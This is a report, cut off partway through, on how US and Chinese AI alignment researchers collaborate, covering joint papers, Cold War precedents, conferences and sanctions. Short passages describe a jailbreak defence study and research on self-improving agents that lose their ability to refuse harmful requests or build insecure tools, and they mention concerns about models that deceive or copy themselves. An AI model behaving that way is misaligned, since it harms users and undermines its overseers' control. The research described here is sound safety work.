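# Scientific exchange on AI alignment between rival research communities

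## Who the rivals are and what counts as collaboration

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the United States, China and their partner countries do this work while their governments compete over the same technology, and many of them work for companies that also compete over it. They share a problem, because a system that escapes its developer's control in California could do harm in Shanghai, and vice versa. This report covers what these communities have done together on alignment.

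How much rival research communities collaborate on AI alignment depends a good deal on what counts as collaboration. People use the word for both a declaration with many signatures and an experiment that two laboratories run side by side, though these are very different achievements.

### Alignment, safety and the frontier

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a recurring survey of the science of AI risk. In the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define misalignment as the tendency of an AI to act against human intentions, values or norms. They leave open whether the intentions that count are the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. Misalignment can arise when developers train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Even if the objective is sound, the system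 can learn a goal that fits its training data and then apply that goal wrongly in a new situation.

AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and protection against misuse. Helping someone make a nerve agent is a safety failure even if the model is doing exactly what that user wants. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

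"Safety" also means somewhat different things in Beijing and Washington. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and senior scientists in both countries. They found worries on both sides about systems that escape human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. In one standard, for example, China's main cybersecurity standards body tells providers to be wary of models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, which are familiar concerns to American alignment researchers. The same standard requires providers to suspend a user who tries three times in a row, or five times in a day, to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content. The American statements include no comparable political content control. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for people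 who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the overlap exists but not how many experts in either country share the worry.

### The rivals

The rivalry between states sets researchers in the United States and allied countries against researchers in China. The two countries are close in talent: Wasil and Durgin cite figures for 2022 that attribute 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers to the United States and 26 percent to China. But they wrote in 2024 that most Chinese language models lagged well behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, take this as confirmation that China's frontier AI had become globally competitive. American policy hardened in the same year. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs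 agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as the international relations researcher Yaqi Li notes in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026).

The other main rivalry is between companies. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) sell similar products, and each employs its own alignment researchers. The worry here is a "race to the bottom", Bengio and colleagues' term for competition that pushes each developer to cut back its safety precautions to gain an advantage. A company that learns how a rival's model misbehaves can use that knowledge for safety and possibly for marketing. The two rivalries also overlap, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and ByteDance compete with the American companies and with each other.

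A looser division separates AI safety research, which studies deceptive behaviour and catastrophic risk in very capable systems, from AI ethics research, which studies present harms such as social bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations stay within one school, and the two schools disagree about what "alignment" ought to mean. Some of that separation is ordinary specialisation. The comparison is still helpful because safety and ethics researchers mostly write separately even though no export controls or trade secrets prevent them from working together.

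Several organisations work in the gaps between rivals:

- The Safe AI Forum is an American nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* sets out. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, and by May 2025 had become independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).
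- Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise for AI safety and governance. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, a former investment banker whose biography appears in Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025).
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Some writers translate its Chinese name as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.
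- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no money from AI companies, though they do give it free use of their models.

CnAISDA is only partly comparable to other AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, that launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. It does not test frontier models, but members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do, so a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would have to find a partner among them. CnAISDA's exact relationship to the Chinese government remains unclear.

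### Coordination and collaboration

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration, and most of the record can be classified this way. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and then pursue those goals independently and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue the goals jointly. The paper uses "cooperation" to cover both, and notes that scholars have no settled usage for these terms, so other writers may well swap them.

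Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards beneficial uses. The signatories undertook no joint work to act on that intent. Their example of collaboration is a model test that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the activity could continue if one party withdrew. The joint test could not have gone ahead without Britain, but if a minister had repudiated the Seoul statement, the other signatories could have carried on as before.

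The two institutes belong to close allies, so their exercise is an example of collaboration, but not between rivals. Coordination between rivals is easier to find than collaboration. For example, the United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which lists problems with alignment to human intent among the sources of risk from frontier AI.

Li's essay in China Focus instead distinguishes policy cooperation, which he says has collapsed, from research cooperation, which he says has intensified. The collapse is easy to support. His evidence for closer research cooperation is a list of bilateral dialogues, a shared glossary of AI terms, signed statements and co-written reports. Most of these concern governance, and few address the technical problem of making a model do what people intend. Several count as coordination under Bucknall and colleagues' definition. Research contact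 between the two countries may therefore have grown without much growth in joint technical work on alignment.

### A ladder of exchange

Coordination and collaboration are broad categories, and it helps to break them into steps according to how much each side has to give up.

| Step | What a participant gives the other side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each other's work | Nothing beyond what it has already published | Papers, code, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify |
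| Meeting | Time, and some view of its own reasoning | Safe AI Forum researchers and Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, March 2026 |
| Signing a text | A public position | The Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Writing together | Drafts, and a say over the conclusions | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Testing each other's systems | Access to a model, and the risk of embarrassing results | The joint exercise by the American and British institutes (allies) |
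| Sharing unpublished findings | Knowledge the other side could not otherwise get | American disclosure of nuclear lock designs to the Soviet Union, early 1960s |

Collaboration in the full sense starts with writing together. Reading requires no agreement, and people can meet for years without agreeing on anything. Signing a text is normally coordination. A consensus statement, a short text that the participants of a meeting draft and sign together, is harder to classify because the drafting is joint work but the text sets out aims for each party to pursue at home.

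The steps measure how much rivals disclose, not how important the work is. A paper that a thousand foreign researchers read and build on may do more for alignment than a joint test whose results nobody uses. Rivals also don't have to take the steps in order. Two companies could test each other's models without having signed a common statement.

A single project can also include people at several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a writing-group member from Concordia AI, senior advisers from Tsinghua, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reviewers. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content, so a country's name on the panel is much weaker evidence of collaboration than a researcher's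 name among the writers. The participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Meta, from the Chinese companies ByteDance and RealAI, and from the Safe AI Forum. Here too, the participant list shows that rivals were involved with the same text, but not who wrote which parts.

METR is hard to place on the ladder because it tests models from several competing companies but doesn't compete with them. Each company gives METR access to its model without having to give a rival access. This is a substitute for cross-testing, in which one company runs its own safety tests on a rival's model, and it requires less trust from the companies.

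### Cold War precedents

People who propose scientific exchange on AI often cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear dangers. The best-known cases involved different degrees of collaboration.

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists of all political persuasions to discuss the threat from thermonuclear weapons. The first Pugwash conference followed in 1957, when a group of 22 met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the invitation of the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. They attended as private individuals, as Pugwash participants still do. The conferences are the model for what diplomats now call a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts from rival states who do not speak for their governments.

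The participants mainly shared arguments. Many of them advised governments at home, so ideas from the meetings could reach official policy. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a history that the Nobel Prize's website reprints, credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in several treaties, from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Pugwash wrote that history itself, and background influence is hard to check. The history's more concrete claims are smaller. One is that Pugwash helped arrange the first visit by Western chemical weapons specialists to a chemical plant in the Eastern bloc, in 1987.

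In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show why a leading country may give technology away. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing anything sensitive about the weapons. Of these two conditions, the second may be harder to meet in AI, where a safety technique can be difficult to separate from the model it protects.

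The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went furthest in letting each side examine the other's systems. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but ratification stalled because they could not agree on how to verify each other's explosions. In 1987 specialists from the weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the governments agreed to set off one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan that September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield at each site, so both governments could compare the measuring methods on the same explosions.

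The cooperation was practical as well as ceremonial. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and reported that the Soviets had invited the American team to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk with its own rig. The US government also had its own interest in the exchange. In a statement on the day of the first explosion, it said openly that it hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, the American method for measuring yield close to the blast (Reagan Library, 1988).

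According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together, and the confidence they built made ratification possible in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, later said that the most important result, above any monitoring procedure, was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists in person. The same history describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The experiment is therefore good evidence that joint testing can turn a political opening into a working agreement, but not that it can create the opening.

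Companies build frontier AI, whereas the Cold War scientists mostly dealt with state programmes, and goodwill among scientists cannot remove that difference. Two governments owned the weapons, test sites and laboratories, so once both had agreed, the foreign team could unload its equipment. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Pugwash and sees a familiar split between the scientists who founded the field and fear its misuse, and those now scaling it up for their own purposes or profit. His contrast is slightly too simple, since Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the scientists he names, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and many alignment researchers work inside the companies doing the scaling. But he is right that those companies have control, and even the American and British institutes carry out their evaluations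 through them. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect each other's frontier models, the developers would still have to open them, or a government would have to be prepared to make them do it.

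## Co-authored safety papers and joint institutions

Researchers can write a paper together without a treaty, an inspection or access to a company's model. That probably makes joint papers the most common form of AI collaboration between American and Chinese researchers. They are also by far the easiest to count, because papers list their authors' names and addresses. China is the United States' largest foreign partner on papers, both in AI generally and in AI safety, but the two countries write together less often than one would expect given the size of their research systems.

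### Counting a joint paper

The main source of figures on safety papers is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which keeps a large database of research publications. According to the *Documentation* for its cross-border dataset, ETO counts a joint paper once for each pair of countries among its authors' institutions, even if several of the institutions are in the same country. An article by authors at New York University, Harvard, Oxford and Peking University therefore counts as one American–British paper, one American–Chinese paper and one British–Chinese paper.

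Statisticians call this full or whole counting. The alternative, fractional counting, splits the credit for each paper among the countries involved. NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, prefers fractional counting for comparing how much countries publish, because whole counting inflates the totals of countries that collaborate a lot. Whole counting is suitable for measuring how often two countries collaborate on papers, but it gives a paper with thirty authors in California and one in Beijing the same weight as an equal partnership.

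A paper's country is determined by the institutions its authors list. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac gives the example of a professor from Chicago who moves to the University of Tokyo and starts producing Japanese papers. This rule has odd results for alignment research. If a Chinese citizen takes a doctorate at Berkeley and writes with an American supervisor, their papers count as purely American. If the student then takes a job at Tsinghua and the two keep working together, their next paper counts as American–Chinese.

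Honorary posts can inflate the figures. If a professor in London with a visiting chair in Beijing lists both addresses, a paper may count as British–Chinese even though no colleague in China worked on it, and the dataset lacks the information on individuals needed to filter out such cases. It also does not record exchanges such as comments on a draft, a debugging session or advice over dinner at a conference. ETO does not cover research that companies keep private, and it cannot estimate how much of that exists.

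Counting co-authored papers by country also misses collaboration between rival companies. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic write a paper together in San Francisco, it counts only as American.

The number of safety papers also depends on how "safety" is defined. ETO trained a machine learning model to identify them using what it calls a very broad definition, which includes security and related concerns, so alignment in the narrow sense is only part of what ETO counts. The model also sometimes includes papers that don't belong. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023 using this method. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found only 2,874 papers that were purely about safety at the conferences they searched. The two searches cover different venues and years, but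 the gap gives some idea of how much the category can vary.

ETO's Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. American and Chinese researchers presumably write their joint papers mostly in English, so the missing papers are mainly ones Chinese researchers wrote among themselves. The data therefore probably make Chinese safety research look more international than it is.

### More papers, but fewer than expected

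The number of joint American–Chinese papers on AI as a whole grew for years. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 9,660 in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. American–British papers, the next largest group, came to 3,560. Growth had slowed by then. ETO found a rise of only about 3 percent from 2020 to 2021, though Japanese government analysts found that joint American–Chinese research across all fields fell by 5 percent that year. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, which also used ETO's data, put the total over a decade at more than 46,000 papers, the most for any pair of countries.

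But the two largest producers of AI research would share many papers even if authors chose their foreign partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to allow for this. They took nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and built, for each year, a set of randomised networks in which every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers. The networks give an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries, and a spread around it. The score for a pair is then

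z = (observed papers − expected papers) / standard deviation.

A score above 2 means that the two countries work together significantly more than their overall rates of collaboration would predict. Totals can mislead without this adjustment. In 2021 France wrote 198 papers with Italy, about 5 percent of Italy's joint papers, and 52 with Tunisia, almost 15 percent of Tunisia's.

On this measure, the United States and China have become less connected since 2000. Joint papers and citations between the two countries both increased, but fell further and further below the expected numbers. Based on averages for 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no significant ties with each other.

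Political rivalry may explain part of this, and Gallo and colleagues do describe the two countries as holding back. But their data suggest that size may also play a part. The most productive countries are mostly drifting away from one another, even inside Europe, where France, Germany, Italy and Britain have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other. Researchers in a large country may find most of their partners at home, or in smaller countries whose researchers seek them out. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States over the same period while moving away from China.

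Researchers in several countries, including France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel, now work more closely with both American and Chinese researchers. An American and a Chinese researcher who never write to each other directly may still co-author a paper organised by someone in Montreal.

It is harder to say whether the distance harms the research. The title of a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists gives the main finding: *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. But researchers who collaborate across the Pacific may well be stronger to begin with, in which case their papers would have high impact even without the collaboration.

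Gallo and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before the 2022 US controls on advanced chips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, extend the coverage to 2025 with 1.4 million publications from another database, the Web of Science. They identify four phases: a network led by the West (2000–2009), the rise of China as a second pole (2010–2016), a peak of collaboration under growing political strain (2017–2021), and "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. They find that China now leads in volume while the United States keeps the more influential position in the network. The peak they describe falls in years when Gallo and colleagues already see a widening gap. The two findings can both hold, because joint work can reach a record and still fall short of what two fast-growing systems would produce by chance.

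Any split between the American and Chinese research systems after 2022 is hard to see at NeurIPS, the best-known machine learning conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the December 2025 conference, up from 134 among 4,497 the year before. The conference grew faster than the number of joint papers, so their share slipped from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

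That drop amounts to about 17 papers. The journalist used a script written by an AI coding tool to search the author lists for institutions, and checked as many of the results by hand as he could. An error of that size is quite possible, so the figures support nothing more precise than "roughly flat." The 3 percent is also a share of all papers, including those with no American or Chinese author, so the share among American papers must be higher. The count covers every topic at the conference, from protein models to faster training, and doesn't separate out safety.

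Many of these partnerships probably began while one researcher was the other's student. A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and advisers often keep working together long after the student has left. If so, the number of joint papers in 2025 partly reflects who could study where some years earlier, and a change in visa policy would take time to affect that number.

### The safety papers

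Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to look at safety research alone. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-author safety papers with Americans, and it kept that place through 2022. A large majority of American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. It therefore misses an especially big jump in safety research that ETO counted in 2023, and much of the current work on large language models.

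Chinese institutions are less prominent in safety than in AI research overall, at least in English-language papers, which leaves American authors fewer potential Chinese partners. About 30 percent of the 45,000 safety articles that ETO found had an author at an American organisation, and 12 percent had one at a Chinese organisation. Among the most-cited tenth, the figures were 44 and 18 percent. Tsinghua University still ranks fifth in the world by number of safety articles, behind Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford among others. Safety is a small part of AI research in both countries and makes up about 2 percent of AI papers worldwide.

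The ranking also depends on the topic. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found 29 American–British papers, 17 American–Canadian, 14 American–German and only 13 American–Chinese. Those 13 are about 3 percent of the 389 papers with an American author. Bias research is more closely tied to national law and the social sciences than work on making image classifiers robust, which may be why Americans collaborate more with British and Canadian researchers. The counts are also small enough that a handful of papers could change the ranking.

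Chinese output has grown since these counts. According to Concordia AI figures reported by Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia AI is a Beijing safety organisation, and its category is narrower than ETO's and closer to alignment. In an earlier survey of the same literature, it described Chinese alignment work as moving beyond refinements of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, towards problems such as aligning several interacting AI agents. Evaluations had begun to cover power-seeking as well as toxic content, but there seemed to be less work on interpreting the internals of frontier models.

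The growth figure covers all Chinese papers, with no breakdown by foreign co-author, so it does not show whether joint papers have also increased. A larger Chinese field gives Americans more potential co-authors, but it also gives researchers in Beijing and Shanghai more colleagues nearby to write with.

### Surveys, appeals and experiments

The work behind a jointly written paper can range from a four-page appeal to a year of experiments, but each counts as one paper in all these statistics.

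*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) is one of the standard overviews of the field. Peking University led the work, and the co-authors included researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The survey sets out four aims for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the research into "forward" alignment, which means training a system to behave as intended, and "backward" alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system's use. It reports no new experiments, but it gives researchers a common framework. A Chinese group led the survey and brought in Western co-authors, which is notable because people often describe alignment as an American field that China has joined late.

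*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, calls on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, and sets out what governments should require of developers. Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal was the first of its 25 authors, who also included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and three researchers from Tsinghua, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue. The paper's value lies mostly in who agreed to it. Nobody had to share data, code or a model to take part, so it is close to a consensus statement despite appearing in a scientific journal.

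Policy institutes have produced more texts of this kind. A China Focus essay lists a March 2025 paper on AI safety as a global public good, by Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. It also describes a glossary by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side. The same essay raises the question of whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. This matters most for position papers, because readers have little to go on except the authors' judgement, whereas a sceptic can check an experiment by running the code again.

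Some experimental papers also have authors on both sides, though they are less famous. One is *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, which studies AI agents that improve themselves as they work by retraining their own model, storing memories of past tasks, building tools or rearranging the steps they follow. The team found that each of these methods could make an agent less safe, even without anyone attacking it. For example, agents that had stored memories of past tasks became worse at refusing harmful requests, and some agents built or reused tools with security holes. The problem appeared even in agents running on leading models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

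This is alignment research in the full sense, on a problem that matters more as agents take on longer tasks. The partnership is lopsided, since most of the authors worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chinese universities, and one, Boyi Wei, at Princeton. An outsider can't tell from the author list whether Wei designed the tests, ran some of them or commented on drafts. Under ETO's rule, the paper would count as one American–Chinese safety paper, the same as the appeal in *Science*.

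### Microsoft Research Asia

A joint laboratory can keep people from both countries working together for years, which a single paper rarely does. The most prominent example in AI software is Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues recount that Bill Gates set it up in 1998 with Kai-Fu Lee as its first head. It is joint in the loose sense that an American company owns it and researchers in China do much of the work.

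Microsoft Research Asia is best known for deep residual networks, which are not safety research. A team there under Kaiming He introduced them in 2015, letting engineers train neural networks with far more layers than before. Kai-Fu Lee, the lab's founding director, later founded 01.AI, one of China's leading developers of open models. People on both sides of the argument about joint institutions cite these facts, since the lab produced research that Microsoft and the rest of the world could use and also trained people for China's AI industry.

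The laboratory has also done safety work, though on a smaller scale. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) surveys what researchers have tried to align models to, from following instructions to respecting human values. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) is more practical, and tests a defence against prompts that trick a model into breaking its own safety rules. The researchers wrapped each user's question in a short text reminding ChatGPT to answer responsibly, and the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from about 67 to 19 percent. The defence takes little effort to apply and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the researchers tested it on an early version of ChatGPT, and it protects against misuse, not misalignment.

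The ChatGPT study had authors from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, universities in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Sony. It is unclear whether a database should list the laboratory under Beijing, which would leave the paper with no American author, or under Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, which would make the paper American–Chinese. For a laboratory with many publications, that choice could noticeably change the national totals.

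### Separation without borders

Some of the distance between American and Chinese researchers might exist even if their governments got on well. Research communities can split without a border between them, as AI safety and AI ethics have.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to find candidates, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. They limited the co-author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one school. Chains of at most five co-author steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network.

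They also stress how much depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sit on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the schools. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the usual pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people are connected to many others. The divide also looks less sharp among regular contributors than the headline result suggests, since 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists.

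They attribute the gap to disagreement about priorities and methods. Ethics researchers object that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI systems already harm. Safety engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something they can build or test. Separate conferences, funders and university departments then keep the two groups apart.

The 83 percent is a share of links between authors and WIRED's 3 percent is a share of papers, so they can't be compared directly. Comparing connections with chance is more informative. Safety and ethics researchers are less connected than they would be at random, and so are American and Chinese researchers. If habit, training and separate funding can reduce connections between people who share a language and often a campus, they probably also explain part of the shortfall between American and Chinese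 researchers, and that part would remain if both governments lifted every restriction.

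## International conferences and the effect of sanctions

Many research partnerships begin at conferences. Machine learning depends on conferences more than most sciences do because its researchers publish much of their best work at three large annual meetings, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, instead of in journals. Anyone can submit a paper, including a doctoral student unknown abroad. But an American foundation runs NeurIPS, so American sanctions law applies to the conference even when it meets in Sydney. In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott over the foundation's interpretation of that law.

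### What an open conference does

Volunteers review anonymous papers for NeurIPS. Under the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), papers are hidden from reviewers at the authors' institutions, and people may not review anyone they have written with in the past three years. An alignment paper from Google DeepMind may therefore go to a reviewer at OpenAI or Tsinghua, who must keep it confidential and may not use its ideas until they are public. Rivals thus see some of each other's unpublished work, though usually only a few months early, and many authors have already posted their papers online by then.

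Peer review at NeurIPS relies on extensive unpaid labour. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, the 2025 conference had more than 20,000 reviewers and over 1,600 area chairs, senior volunteers who each oversee the reviews for a batch of papers.

Workshops are smaller meetings within the conference, where researchers on a single topic can present unfinished work. They suit newer alignment problems that have no settled method yet. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals this year and allows up to eight organisers per workshop. Organisers from different countries or companies have to choose speakers and papers together, so even a one-day workshop involves some collaboration.

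The rest of the exchange is informal and leaves few records. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA, and recruiters for one company with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing spoke both English and Chinese. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* summarises data from the research centre Carnegie China, which followed the careers of 10,280 authors at the 2025 conference. About 4,100 of them now work in China and 3,500 in the United States. Almost all of those working in China took their first degree there, compared with only 34 percent of those working in the United States. American employers therefore have more to lose than Chinese employers do if foreign researchers stop coming to these meetings.

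Conferences also let researchers argue about what alignment is for. At ICML in Seoul in 2026, the prize for the best position paper went to a warning that the alignment community is unintentionally building a toolkit for censorship, as cnyes' *ICML 2026開幕 擴散模型包攬大獎 DeepSeek成為焦點* reports. On this view, methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback could become infrastructure for controlling content. A Tsinghua team won one of the main research prizes at the same meeting. Chinese developers have to follow political content rules, so researchers can presumably discuss this concern more easily in Seoul than in Beijing.

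### Alignment forums in Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese institutions have also invited Western alignment researchers to their own conferences. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, held a forum on safety and alignment at its annual conference. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video and took questions from the academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. Altman asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, when OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. The other speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Huang Minlie of Tsinghua.

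A forum like this can make a subject respectable. At this one, run by a leading Chinese institute, Chinese students heard some of the best-known people in AI treat alignment as a serious technical problem. But a video talk requires little of the speaker and offers no chance to meet future co-authors informally afterwards.

Hinton went to Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025. He proposed that national safety institutes work together on training AI systems to be benevolent. He thought the techniques for this might be largely separate from those that make a system more intelligent, in which case countries could share them without giving away their lead. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, held a forum on frontier AI safety at the same event. American companies mostly stayed away, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told WIRED that Elon Musk's xAI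 was the only major American laboratory to send staff.

The Shanghai conference is also a trade fair and a diplomatic event. At the 2025 opening, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Safety researchers who speak there reach Chinese officials and companies they wouldn't meet at NeurIPS, but they also lend some prestige to a government initiative. The hosts choose the speakers, so these forums mainly help people who are already well known. Junior researchers need conferences with open submissions, and sanctions can do the most damage there.

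### Three American lists

US agencies keep several lists of foreign organisations, with very different consequences for anyone who deals with them.

The harshest US sanctions list is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the American assets of everyone on the list and forbids "US persons" from nearly all dealings with them, including services. US persons include American citizens and organizations such as a nonprofit registered in California. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at about 873.

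OFAC also maintains a list of companies that it links to China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded securities, but the restriction does not cover other dealings, such as ordinary sales or reviewing the companies' papers.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation. Published research generally falls outside these controls because it is already public.

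The organisations that came up most often in the NeurIPS dispute were on the two milder lists:

| Organisation | SDN list | Treasury's investment-ban list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, since 2019 |
| SMIC, a chipmaker | No | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, since 2020 |
| Megvii, a facial recognition company | No | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, since 2019 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | No | No | Yes, since 2020 |

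Press accounts often mixed up the lists. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly puts Huawei, SMIC and Megvii on the SDN list. Yicai Global (2026) reported that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list". WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* also places the Entity List in the database NeurIPS linked to, and names Tencent among the companies affected. But the database was OFAC's search tool, which covers only the lists OFAC administers. Harbin Institute of Technology should not have appeared in it, nor should Tencent, which the Defense Department had put on its own separate list in January 2025.

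### Is peer review a service?

If a university or company is on the SDN list, the legal question is whether reviewing a paper by its researchers counts as providing the institution with a service. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", so an American can import a book or journal article from a sanctioned country. As *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* explains, the exemption covers finished works but not services that help someone create them. Peer review is hard to classify because the reviewer receives a complete manuscript but asks for changes, and the authors revise the paper in response.

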